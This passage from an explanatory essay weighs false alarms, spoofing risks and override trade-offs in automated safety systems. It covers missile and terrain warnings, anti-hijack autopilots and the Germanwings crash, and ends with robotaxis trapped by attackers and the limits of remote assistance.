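The peacetime false-alarm rate in this example may be too low. Faqir counted terrain warnings in cruise at 12 times that rate, and if missile alarms were falsely triggered as often, only about one peacetime alarm in 12,000 would be real. Missile danger and deception already occur together in some places. In March 2026, Singapore's aviation regulator, CAAS (2026), warned of a high risk from missiles in Iranian airspace and of false terrain alerts across the region.

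Suppose the aircraft carries 300 people and an immediate, violent turn raises the chance of surviving a missile by 50 percentage points. When the alarm is real, the turn saves 150 lives on average. Suppose also that each turn injures 110 people, as Flight 72's dives did. In peaceful airspace, turning at 1,000 alarms would then save about 150 lives and injure 110,000 people. In the besieged city, even with the extra false alarms, it would save about 30,000 lives and injure 110,000 people, or fewer if everyone was strapped in.

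With the same equipment, an automatic escape could therefore be right over the city but indefensible on an ordinary holiday flight. The airline or commander has to decide before take-off whether to allow it. An enemy can then undermine that decision without firing anything, by forging alarms so that a smaller share of them are real.

### What each defence costs

Requiring two different sensors to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If a second sensor in the besieged city has the same error rates as the first, and the two err independently, false alarms fall from one flight in 50 to one in 2,500. The share of alarms that are real rises from 20 to 92 per cent. But the system misses 2 per cent of missiles instead of 1, and has to wait for the slower sensor.

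The need for independent sensors is the weak point, because an attacker will look for one trick that fools both. For example, receivers that use several satellite systems can be more reliable, but IATA questions their value against interference that covers the whole range of satellite frequencies. Flight 72 is another caution, because its two good data units did not help while the software acted on the bad one.

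Plausibility checks test whether a signal makes physical sense. For TCAS, Longo and colleagues (2024) favour comparing an aircraft's reported altitude with the direction its signal comes from, and its apparent closing speed with the shift in the signal's frequency. Airlines could add these checks one aircraft at a time. However, real signals are noisy, so a strict check will sometimes reject a real aircraft, and a check that waits for more readings leaves less time to react.

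Cryptographic proof of the sender's identity would be a stronger defence, but almost every aircraft would need new equipment. Until all of them had it, TCAS would still have to respond to older transponders, and a forger could imitate one. Ignoring older transponders would prevent this, but it would also remove protection against real collisions with the aircraft that carry them.

Limiting how hard an automated system can manoeuvre reduces the harm from a false alarm, even if nobody recognises the alarm as false. TCAS already has this advantage because its manoeuvres are gentle, but they would not avoid a missile. For the simple missile in the earlier calculation, the best-timed 7 g turn produced a miss of 18.6 metres. The miss distance shrinks in proportion to the g-force of the turn, so a 2 g limit would reduce it to 5.3 metres, well inside a lethal radius of 10 metres.

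Height limits involve a similar trade-off, since they block false warnings but can also silence real ones. One Reagan crew reported being at about 1,200 feet when told to descend. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below roughly 1,000 feet, which an aircraft descending at the standard rate would reach in about 8 seconds, so a phantom could not have triggered instructions to descend all the way to the ground. But *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* (Wise, 2025) reports that in the January 2025 collision, the airliner's crew heard "traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact, and the system then silenced further spoken warnings because the aircraft was low. Nobody can know whether another warning would have saved them.

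Human confirmation works well when the operator has time and a source of information the attacker has not tampered with. At 32,000 feet, a pilot can dismiss a terrain warning by glancing at the barometric altimeter, which does not use GPS. A computer could make the same comparison faster, and there seems to be little reason for the warning to sound at that height at all. An operator has no time to confirm a warning about a missile a few seconds away.

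Locating the transmitter can protect later crews, though not the first. The 2026 study by Longo and colleagues describes a method that combines the bearings and distances in several aircraft's advisories. Applied to the Reagan data, the method narrowed the likely source to an area of about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters, within an hour of the first alert. In simulations with a moving transmitter, the search area was about 30 times larger than usual, so investigators would notice that the method had failed.

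### Crews who learn to ignore alarms

In The Guardian's *Flying in the new age of conflict*, a UK airline pilot described taking no action on a terrain warning during GPS spoofing. This was the right decision because the crew knew they were at a safe altitude, but the pilot worried that such events desensitise crews. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup, a group of pilots, controllers and manufacturers that studied the problem in 2024, shared that worry. It called the number of false alerts "astounding" and feared that they could undermine decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

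Its guidance suggests that crews switch off the forward-looking part of the terrain warning at cruise altitude, where their airline's procedures allow it. This spares them alarms they would be right to ignore, which helps them stay in the habit of obeying the rest. But a crew that forgets to switch the function back on will descend without it, which adds a new risk of crashing.

On approach, an aircraft's altitude no longer proves a terrain warning false, but obeying the warning causes only a short delay. Deșteptarea reports that a Dan Air crew in Romania lost GPS, received a terrain warning, abandoned the landing and climbed, then landed about 25 minutes later with help from controllers. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 25-minute delay is worth accepting even if only one warning in 800,000 is real. Abandoning a landing carries some danger, which raises that threshold, but probably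 not by enough to justify ignoring the warning.

Even a narrow exception to the rule that pilots obey warnings causes trouble. The ATSB's *Part 121 operator instructing flight crew to ignore Ground Proximity Warning System* (2026) describes an Australian airline whose crews could receive a terrain warning if an engine failed after take-off from one airport, even though the planned route cleared the ground. The airline told them to verify their position before disregarding it. Someone complained that such a warning might come within 30 seconds of impact and that pilots could learn to dismiss other warnings. The airline disagreed on both points, but the regulator considered it a safety concern. The airline eventually changed the route so that the warning should no longer sound, and withdrew the advice.

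That is the best solution when possible, because it removes the false alarm without changing the crew's habits. But nobody can redesign an enemy's behaviour in the same way. An attacker who wanted crews to ignore a missile warning could forge one every day for a week and fire on the eighth day. A crew that checked its records would find that every previous alarm had been false.

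## Autopilots that hijackers could not switch off

A fighter pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery, and an airliner's crew can disconnect an autopilot that is flying a TCAS advisory. The designers of both systems assumed that the person at the controls would want to land safely. On 11 September 2001, hijackers took over four airliners and flew three of them into buildings. Within months, engineers were proposing aircraft whose automation could override anyone in the cockpit.

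### Three designs

Edward Lee, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed Soft Walls, a set of virtual no-fly zones enforced by the aircraft's own control system (Salon, *A no-fly zone for terrorism*, 2001). Boeing went further in a patent that it applied for in 2003 and received in 2006. *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel* (Brown, Cameron and colleagues, 2004) describes an autopilot that nobody on board can disengage. A third design, the Emergency Avoidance System, came from SAFEE, a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2008 and whose 32 partners included Airbus, BAE Systems and Thales (*SAFEE Final Publishable Report*, 2008).

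| | Soft Walls | Boeing patent | SAFEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The aircraft approaches forbidden airspace | Force on the cockpit door, a button pressed by the crew, or a signal from the ground | A computer concludes that the crew have lost control |
| What the aircraft does | Resists turns towards the zone | Flies away from populated areas, circles, or lands itself at a chosen site | Avoids terrain and forbidden areas, and can follow a route without the crew |
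| Who can end it | The pilot, but only by turning away | A ground crew after landing or, in one version, officials by radio | The pilots, after completing a checklist |
| How far it got | Simulation | A patent that describes no tests | Simulator trials with professional pilots |

Soft Walls takes the least control from the pilot. According to SpaceDaily, if a no-fly zone is on the left and the pilot banks left, the computer banks right, gently at first. The pilot can still fly anywhere else. Boeing's research division, Phantom Works, joined the project. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft would carry the zones' coordinates in an onboard database. *Soft Walls Implemented Through the Ptolemy II/Flight Simulator* (Ahmadi, 2003) presented a version that ran with Berkeley's modelling software.

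Boeing's design disconnects the cockpit controls, bypasses the circuit breakers that people on board can reach, and powers the autopilot through a separate supply. Brown and colleagues argue that locked doors and armed guards can both fail because a person may give way when a hijacker threatens to kill passengers. If nobody on board can fly the aircraft, a hijacker can't gain control of it through such threats.

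SAFEE's system similarly blocks unauthorised commands to the flight controls, electrical circuits, hydraulics and engines. The block is meant to be reversible in flight, but a checklist alone would not show whether a pilot or a hijacker was following it. The researchers wrote the checklist only to illustrate the idea, and concluded that the procedure for handing back control needed special attention.

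### Emergencies near a wall

The amount of airspace a wall takes up depends on the aircraft's speed. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary needs at least one turning radius to avoid crossing it:

turning radius = speed² ÷ (g × tangent of the bank angle)

At 250 metres per second and 25 degrees of bank, an aircraft's turning radius is nearly 14 kilometres. At 75 metres per second, a typical landing speed, it is about 1.2 kilometres. The White House is about 5 kilometres from Reagan National Airport, so a wall around it would have to start turning a fast aircraft away before it reached the airport, but still let slower ones land. Software that accounts for speed could do this, but it would leave a crew in trouble very little room to manoeuvre.

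Pilots immediately raised this problem in a forum thread started by Grumpy01, *Soft Walls. or Who's flying the airplane?* One contributor wrote that a pilot caught in a microburst, a violent downdraught, might have to enter restricted airspace to save the aircraft. American rules allow a captain to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. Another contributor objected to steering a jet in trouble into a crowded neighbourhood to protect the White House. The comments are anonymous, but the objection is serious.

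Lee's design partly answers this by opposing only the turns that lead into the zone. That may be enough for a crew with working engines and height to spare. It would help less in a case like the one in January 2009, when birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 leaving New York. The captain landed it on the Hudson River beside Manhattan, saving all 155 people. At a gliding speed of about 100 metres per second, the turning radius is about 2.2 kilometres, wider than the river. A wall around Manhattan could therefore have resisted some of the captain's turns, and an aircraft without engine power cannot regain the height it loses in a detour.

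Forum contributors also pointed out that hijackers who were kept away from a landmark could crash into houses instead. Walls around every residential area would leave aircraft almost nowhere to fly. Soft Walls could still prevent the most destructive attacks, but it would not protect the people on board.

### Deciding that the crew have lost control

Soft Walls responds only to where the aircraft is going, whereas the other two designs have to determine who is flying it. A mistake there would take control of a working aircraft away from a competent crew.

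Boeing's door sensor would not respond to force below a set threshold, which should exclude most accidental knocks. But a drunk passenger can pound on a door as hard as a hijacker. Under the strictest version of the design, this would lock the crew out of the controls for the rest of the flight.

SAFEE tried to weigh more evidence. Cameras, microphones and chemical sensors would look for signs such as nervousness or explosives. A Bayesian network would combine these signs, updating the probability of each threat as evidence arrived and allowing for innocent explanations of suspicious behaviour. The researchers planned to build the network from the judgements of about 20 security experts, but only nine of the experts' models were complete. Merging those nine produced a network that was not good enough to use, so the researchers used a single expert's model instead.

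Ten crews, usually two pilots and a member of cabin staff, then tried the threat-assessment computer in a simulator. Researchers on the SAFEE project found no evidence that the crews judged threats better with it than without it. Many liked that it picked up warning signs but had reservations about letting it interpret them or suggest responses. The researchers never connected it to the real sensors, so they could not predict how often it would raise a false alarm.

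The researchers tested the avoidance system separately over 15 days, with a simplified version of the threat computer. Pilots flew a hijacking scenario that included attempts to hit the ground. The system kept the aircraft clear of the terrain, although the researchers wanted larger safety margins. Airline pilots questioned whether it should engage automatically at all.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the trigger would have to be. Removing the override saves lives overall if:

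attacks stopped × lives saved in each > wrong lockouts × average lives lost in each

The rarity of attacks matters here as much as it did for missile alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone at the controls attacks once in 100 million flights, and that the system has an 80 per cent chance of saving the 150 people on board. It would then save 120 lives on average. If one wrong lockout in 100 ends in a crash that kills 150, each wrong lockout causes an average of 1.5 deaths. The system therefore breaks even at 80 wrong lockouts in those 100 million flights, or one in 1.25 million. The terrain warnings that Faqir counted in cruise were 1,500 times as frequent as that.

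SAFEE's engineers built a fingerprint and camera system to check pilots' identity in the cockpit, but decided against requiring pilots to pass the check before using the controls, because the system might reject a genuine pilot. Instead, it would check the crew after a suspicious event, such as an unexplained change of course or radio silence, and send the result to the ground.

### Moving the override to the ground

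If nobody on board can be trusted, people on the ground could take control instead. Lee objected that attackers could jam or hack the radio link, or seize a control centre and hijack aircraft from there, SpaceDaily reports. His design avoids the link by keeping the map on board, but it still depends on GPS, so forged signals could give it a false position relative to the walls.

Boeing's answer to jamming is to let the aircraft follow commands stored on board. Brown and colleagues also suggest a dedicated link for these messages. Neither measure would stop an attacker who can send a convincing order to engage the autopilot. Locking out the crews of many aircraft at once would create an emergency even if the attacker did not steer them. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Remote-Control Airplane Software* asked how many simultaneous incidents the ground stations could handle.

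The version that lets officials disengage the system by radio also undermines Boeing's argument about threats, because a hijacker who knows about it can threaten passengers until someone on the ground releases the controls. Officials may be better placed to refuse than a pilot who can hear the passengers, but they would still face the kind of decision that the patent was supposed to remove. Without a remote release, though, a false activation could not end until the aircraft landed.

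### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The copilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

The locked door had been one of the main responses to the 2001 attacks. Brown and colleagues had worried that a pilot might open it under pressure. In this case the pilot was the attacker and refused to open the door, which kept everyone else out. This is the best argument for removing the override, because the ordinary safeguards all depended on the person in the cockpit wanting to protect the passengers.

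The three designs would probably have done very differently:

- Soft Walls would have done nothing if its zones covered only cities and landmarks. It would have needed to treat the mountains as forbidden too.
- Boeing's door sensor might have saved the aircraft by accident. By the French investigators' timeline, someone began knocking on the door about six minutes before the crash and struck it violently in the last minute and a half. The sensor could have mistaken the captain for a hijacker and taken control from the copilot, which was the right result for the wrong reason.
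- SAFEE's computer might have noticed the change of course and the silence on the radio. But the copilot's fingerprint would have been genuine. A strict check that each pilot was in the correct seat could have caught the captain's absence, but it would also have objected whenever a pilot went to the toilet, and for that reason the researchers suggested relaxing it.

SAFEE's researchers wrote a scenario called "The Inside Job", about an attack with an insider's help. They left it out of the crew trials because it produced no in-flight warning signs that their systems could detect.

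With Boeing's design, ground staff might have intervened, since controllers could see the descent and got no reply to their calls. But a rapid descent with a silent crew can also mean that the pilots are busy dealing with a loss of cabin pressure. Officials would have had a few minutes to choose between these explanations. Taking control would also be right if the pilots were unconscious, so the serious mistake would be to take it from a crew who were handling the emergency.

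A simpler defence would have been an automatic ground-avoidance system like Auto GCAS, but without a cancel switch. It would not have had to identify who was flying or their intentions. An even smaller change would have been an autopilot that rejects a target altitude below the terrain ahead. That would have blocked the copilot's method, though he could still have flown the aircraft down by hand.

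Neither measure would stop a pilot determined to crash in some other way, such as by shutting down the engines. Blocking engine shutdown as well, as SAFEE proposed, would take away controls that a legitimate crew needs when an engine catches fire. Preventing more kinds of sabotage therefore leaves the computer with more emergencies to handle by itself.

After the Germanwings crash, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, rather than recommending new automation. They later let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to follow the recommendation.

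### The idea returns in a fighter

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent system most similar to Soft Walls, software that keeps an aircraft inside limits on height, g-force and position. The software is designed to supervise human and AI pilots, not to stop hijackers. It has flown on the X-62A, the jet that later carried the Have Remy agents.

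The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a standard escape now, usually a level turn through 180 degrees. From this it works out the margin that would remain, and mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command

λ = e^(−β × margin)

Here λ is the computer's share of control, and β sets how abruptly it takes over. If β is 0.5 per second, the computer has less than 1 per cent of the control with 10 seconds of margin, 37 per cent with 2 seconds, and all of it when no margin is left. The pilot feels the resistance grow gradually, much as Lee proposed.

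In September 2024 the system passed all 14 of its test points over five flights, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. During the g-force test the aircraft exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the controls took time to respond. The results show that a computer can smoothly override a pilot's stick inputs in a real jet. But 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19 per cent, and the pilots tested the limits only through the flight controls. A hijacker could also try to cut the power or corrupt the position data.

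### Why airliners do not have it

No airline is known to use any of the three designs. Patent rights are unlikely to be the main obstacle, and Google already lists the Canadian version of Boeing's patent, also titled *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, as expired. The European work continued until 2010 in a project called SOFIA, which took up SAFEE's plan for an aircraft that could return and land by itself (Bueno, 2010, *SOFIA Final Publishable Activity Report*).

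The SAFEE project had concluded that most of the basic technology for such a landing existed or soon would. The harder problem was making it resistant to failure, because it would operate when no reliable person was on board to correct it. Fitting it to existing aircraft looked uneconomic, so airlines would have to introduce it with new ones. Airliners often fly for 25 years or more, and for much of that time hijackers could choose an aircraft without it.

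Many of the people SAFEE consulted accepted that automatic return and landing would reduce terrorism but were reluctant to have it. They also had legal reasons to hesitate. International rules make the captain responsible for the flight, and SAFEE's lawyers found that these rules did not provide for a captain who had no way to regain control. A captain with less authority also has less responsibility, and the lawyers expected European manufacturers to be liable for defects without proof of fault. A company that sold such a system would be accepting liability each time it wrongly locked out the crew, although most of its aircraft would never face the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

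## Robotaxis attacked with passengers inside

Boeing's patent proposed an autopilot that nobody on board could switch off. Passengers in Waymo robotaxis are already in a similar position, because they cannot take over the driving. An attacker outside the car can't steer it either, but can keep it from moving by standing next to it.

### Two attacks in San Francisco

In January 2026, a man crossed the street in front of Doug Fulop's Waymo taxi, then turned back and attacked it. According to The Star, he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and open its locked doors, and raged at the passengers for giving money to a robot. Fulop thought it was too dangerous to get out and run. Waymo's support staff refused to move the car, but stayed on the phone and told the passengers they would be all right with the doors locked.

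The man did not break through the windows, but Fulop believes he would have if he had kept hitting one instead of alternating between them. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on. This distracted him, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. The police arrived shortly afterwards.

Sherman Watson's experience on 9 May 2026 was worse. He was in the front passenger seat when his Waymo stopped at a traffic light at Pierce and Lombard streets late at night. One of two men grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they smashed its windows and climbed on it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Support staff declined his request to move the car. Barmann adds that Watson was trapped for about ten minutes and could not sound the horn. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and later sought therapy. Neither account covers how the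 attack ended.

Waymo refused to give Watson the car's video of the attack. The police classified the incident as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, which owned the damaged car, wanted to press charges. Watson therefore depended on Waymo for evidence as well as rescue.

Both cars behaved as if the attackers were pedestrians. The cars stayed still, so they apparently detected the men, but nothing suggests the software could distinguish a person hitting the car from one walking past. Of the four steps in an evasion, the cars failed at recognising the attack.

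### Rare events, and riders who still prefer the robot

A Waymo spokesperson called the attack on Fulop's car a "rare occurrence", and that is probably true per trip. But Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, so even one attack per million trips would mean 15 a year. The company has not given a rate. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* described a string of such incidents in 2024, including one in which a man pulled a knife beside a stopped car, waved it and walked away. The reporter could not find a robotaxi passenger who had suffered a violent assault or robbery. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert, told the paper that the problem would grow as fleets went from 100 cars to 10,000.

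Some riders who have been attacked in a robotaxi still prefer a car without a driver. In Los Angeles, five men surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. He felt safe inside, and it reassured him that the car's cameras were recording the men. He thought a driver might have made him hand over his wallet. The men gave up after about five minutes.

In 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside, KQED reported. She later said she felt like "a sitting duck". She still considered Waymo safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable in other ways.

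These riders are making a sensible comparison, because human drivers also put passengers at risk. Waymo says that over their first 127 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. A passenger could therefore be safer overall in a robotaxi and still have good reason to object to how it responds to an attack.

### Why the car stays still

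Someone standing beside a car may step back into its path, bend down to pick something up or fall under a wheel. A stationary car will not run that person over, whatever they do. The rule of staying stopped is also easy to test, and it usually delays the car by only a few seconds, since most pedestrians want to get out of the road.

The problem with the rule is that everyone can learn it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study who gives way at crossings, and concluded that pedestrians will be able to behave "with impunity" around such risk-averse cars. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models a similar game in which the pedestrian decides whether to step out, and then the car decides whether to brake. One solves the game by working backwards from the car's decision to the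 pedestrian's.

The table below gives invented figures for how many seconds each side loses in such a game. In a collision, each side loses a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| | Car brakes | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | Person 0, car 5 | Person 1,000,000, car 1,000,000 |
| Person waits | Person 5, car 5 | Person 5, car 0 |

Once a pedestrian has stepped out, the car's much better choice is to brake, so a pedestrian who knows this will step out and save 5 seconds.

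The same is true of a human driver, but a pedestrian can't be certain that the driver is sober and paying attention. If *p* is the chance that the driver fails to brake, stepping out is worthwhile only when:

p × 1,000,000 < 5

So *p* must be below 1 in 200,000. A driver who fails to stop for one person in 100,000 is very reliable, but still dangerous enough to keep a careful pedestrian on the kerb. Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the pedestrian knows a driverless car will not be drunk or distracted. The threat disappears as long as the car has room to brake.

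A pedestrian gains 5 seconds and walks on, which ends the game, but an attacker wants the car to stay, so the delay itself is his reward and grows for as long as he stands there. The table also leaves out the passengers. Watson thought he would die during his ten-minute wait, but on the table's scale that wait is only a loss of 600 seconds for the car, which is still trivial beside a collision.

### Giving the car a credible threat

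Engineers use the term "freezing robot" for a machine that yields so readily that it can't make progress. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible solution on a small self-driving vehicle. In their model, the vehicle and the pedestrian approach the same point in steps, and at each step both choose to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither will, which gives the pedestrian a reason to let the vehicle go first.

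In one experiment, 27 people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants took tiny steps to match its speed. The pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts and the vehicle 43 per cent, whereas a car that always yielded would have won almost none.

The model fitted the pedestrians' behaviour best if they considered a collision only as bad as a 3-second delay, so they were evidently not very afraid of this vehicle. They also knew that a human passenger could stop it at once by releasing a switch. The passenger had to do so three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to deliberately testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Knowing that a robotaxi will stop probably also emboldens people who want to trap it.

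To use this cure against attackers, a company would have to program its cars to accept a small chance of running someone over. That would be hard to defend, and the threat might not work on a man in a rage. The experiment also involved one cooperative person at a time and did not let the vehicle steer around anyone. But Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle may not need to threaten a collision, because people also dislike having it come uncomfortably close. This supports letting a trapped car edge forward more than it supports letting the car drive at someone.

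### What remote staff can and cannot do

The obvious alternative is to ask one of the remote staff that robotaxi companies employ. Most companies use these staff for remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, the person controls the steering and speed directly.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use these staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told him that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This works for a lost connection, but stopping at the roadside during an attack leaves the vehicle exposed to its attackers.

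Waymo's agents do not watch its cars continuously. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, and an agent usually answers within seconds, according to Waymo's reply to Markey. The car can reject the agent's advice. Waymo says the system is not designed to help with evasive action, which the car handles itself. This arrangement works badly in an attack, because a car waiting for a pedestrian to move may not detect anything ambiguous and so may not send a request. Passengers have to alert support staff, who then have to get the car to move even though it is following its rules correctly.

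If a Waymo car is stuck in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the company had never used this tool outside training. The tool was made for an empty shoulder and would need new safeguards before an agent could use it with people around the car. Still, it shows that Waymo had already accepted that a remote person may sometimes set a stopped car moving.

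Tesla goes further by letting remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph, though they may take over only when it is moving at 2 mph or less and everything else has failed. They can also nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. A car surrounded by attackers is already stationary, so it meets the speed condition, and 10 mph is three times walking pace. Tesla describes this as a way to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for someone to reach it, but its letter does not mention attacks.

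Companies can often stop a car more easily than they can move one. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes how Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted the police because two 15-year-old passengers were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Stopping is a sensible default when the danger is inside the car or comes from its own driving, but it helps an attacker outside.

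### Delay, staffing and bad advice

Remote driving depends on a quick connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. The average one-way delays in the report range from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's are 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds. Tesla supplied no figures, although it is the company that drives cars remotely.

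The delay counts twice, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back:

distance travelled = speed × (delay out + delay back + operator's reaction time)

At 10 mph, a car with Waymo's American delays would travel 1.3 metres before a command could take effect, even if the operator reacted instantly. With the Philippine delays, it would travel 2.2 metres. In either case, the car would hit someone standing a metre ahead before it could respond. At 2 mph the distances are 27 and 45 centimetres, and a one-second reaction time would add another 90 centimetres. A remote driver would therefore need the car's own collision avoidance to stay on, at least for people directly ahead.

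Delay explains much less about why nobody helped Fulop and Watson. The attacks on them lasted minutes, far longer than people in Lu and colleagues' experiment needed to work out where the surrounding cars were. Even a slow operator would have had time to look through the cameras, talk to the passengers and choose a path.

Staffing may be a bigger limit. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, or about 43 cars per agent. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* notes that about half of the agents worked in the Philippines, and that only the American emergency team deals with collisions and the police. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's analysis *SB 1246* (2026) cites studies in which one assistant could handle 2 to 12 cars. In one of those studies people monitored simulated cars, whereas Waymo's agents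 only answer requests, so one agent per 43 cars could well be enough on an ordinary night.

Waymo's remote staff would not be enough when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled the traffic lights, and more than a thousand Waymos froze. Even if every agent worldwide had been helping cars in San Francisco, each would have had at least 14 to deal with. A passenger attacked that evening might have waited a long time for help. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out how close to capacity those staff normally are.

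Remote assistants also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo and the other companies say their cars will ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it.

During an attack, an agent would help most by telling the car that the man at the window is an attacker, but the car has no good way of checking this. If the agent is wrong, the car may try to get away from a confused or injured person who needed help. A sensible design would let the agent's judgement change where and when the car tries to leave, but not whether it brakes for someone in front of it.

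### Ways to get the passengers out

Any general loosening of the stop rule would affect far more pedestrians than attackers. Waymo provided about 400,000 paid trips a week in early 2026. If a car stopped close to someone five times on each trip, there would be 2 million such stops a week, and a looser rule that injured a person at one stop in a million would injure two people a week.

If attackers trap the car on one trip in 100,000, there are four attacks a week. The looser rule would have to prevent an injury in half of them to prevent as many injuries as it causes, yet most of the reported attacks ended without one. If the exception applied only to attacks that a human has confirmed, then even if moving the car injured someone in one of every 100, it would injure about two people a year instead of two a week. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough to favour a narrow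 exception over the looser rule.

**A slow creep** is the gentlest such exception. At 2 mph (0.9 metres per second), a car is slower than a person walking (about 1.4), so passengers won't escape an attacker this way unless the creep opens a gap through which the car can accelerate. It might have helped Fulop, whose attacker moved from window to window, but it would have helped Watson less while a man was holding the bumper. It could also trap a foot under a wheel or throw off someone who had climbed on. Once attackers discover that the creeping car won't touch them, they can stop it again by standing still.

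**Early avoidance** means acting before the attacker reaches the car. Watson noticed a silhouette approaching in the dark as his car pulled up. Someone walking from 10 metres away takes about 7 seconds to reach the car, which is plenty of time for a computer to respond. Identifying the right person is much harder. If 20 people pass close to the car on each trip and attackers trap the car on one trip in 100,000, then one passer-by in 2 million is an attacker. If a detector caught 99 per cent of attackers and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, only about one in 2,000 of its alarms would be correct.

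The car's response to those alarms would have to be harmless to innocent people, such as stopping further behind the vehicle in front so that it has room to pull out. Driving through a red light would be too dangerous. The detector might also learn to flag people by their clothes or skin colour.

California law lets emergency officials send a company a message naming an area that its cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to pass this on to its fleet. These messages could prevent a repeat of February 2024, when a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown broke a Waymo's windows and set it ablaze with fireworks, as Fortune (2024) reported, but they would not protect a car from one man who attacks it at a traffic light.

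Koopman suggests **a trained crisis team**. He doubts that ordinary call-centre workers should drive cars out of danger, because they would probably not work out what was happening in time to help the passenger. He thinks a small group of highly skilled specialists with full control of the car might do better. If there were four attacks a week, each lasting ten minutes, the team would spend 40 minutes a week handling them. Nearly all of the cost would therefore go on keeping people available around the clock and in practice on simulators, much as for pilots.

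Remote driving by specialists looks like the most promising option for attacks that last several minutes. The specialists could see all round the car, speak to the passengers and warn the attacker through a loudspeaker. But the remote-driving link gives hackers another target, as Lee warned about airliners. Remote driving also depends on the car's cameras. In 2024 a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it, and a remote driver would have had no better view than the software. Koopman adds that the industry is not ready to say who would be responsible for what the human driver did.

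**A passenger override** would be faster, since the passenger already knows what is going on. But the passenger may be terrified, drunk or 15 years old. An attacker who breaks a window could also reach the control, or force the passenger to use it, which is the threat Boeing's patent was meant to defeat.

Some weaker overrides avoid most of this. The simplest is a horn. A passenger could also have a button that signals an attack, so that the car takes any clear path, including backwards, while still braking for people. Auto GCAS shares control in a similar way when it lets pilots pull harder but ignores their attempts to roll. Some passengers would press the button because they were late, so a human would need to check the cameras before the car changed its behaviour.

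Waymo currently tells passengers to stay locked in the car and call the police. This protects everyone outside the car, and in most of the known cases the attacker lost interest. It fails when the attacker is persistent enough to break the glass or start a fire, and passengers cannot know beforehand whether that will happen. Getting out is also dangerous. Gazetteer SF mentions a group of women who left their Waymo while men were jumping on and off it, and were locked out.

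Police can act quickly once they are at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video from a shooting in Austin, Texas, in which an officer who was already close by reached an unresponsive Waymo after about 30 seconds. He scanned a code on its side to contact the company, got in after another 30 seconds, and then took nearly a minute to disengage the software and drive the car away. In San Francisco, however, the police reached Fulop after his attacker had let the car go.

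### California's new law

California's Senate Bill 1246, as a state senate committee described it in April 2026, would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 remote workers on duty, compared with Waymo's 70. Technicians would have had to reach an incident within 10 minutes, and every car would have needed a manual override that emergency workers and trained staff could use.

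The governor signed a weaker version on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no staffing ratio. Companies must dispatch a technician immediately when officials ask for one, but the Department of Motor Vehicles will set guidelines for how soon the technician should arrive. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. These requirements do not apply to remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines.

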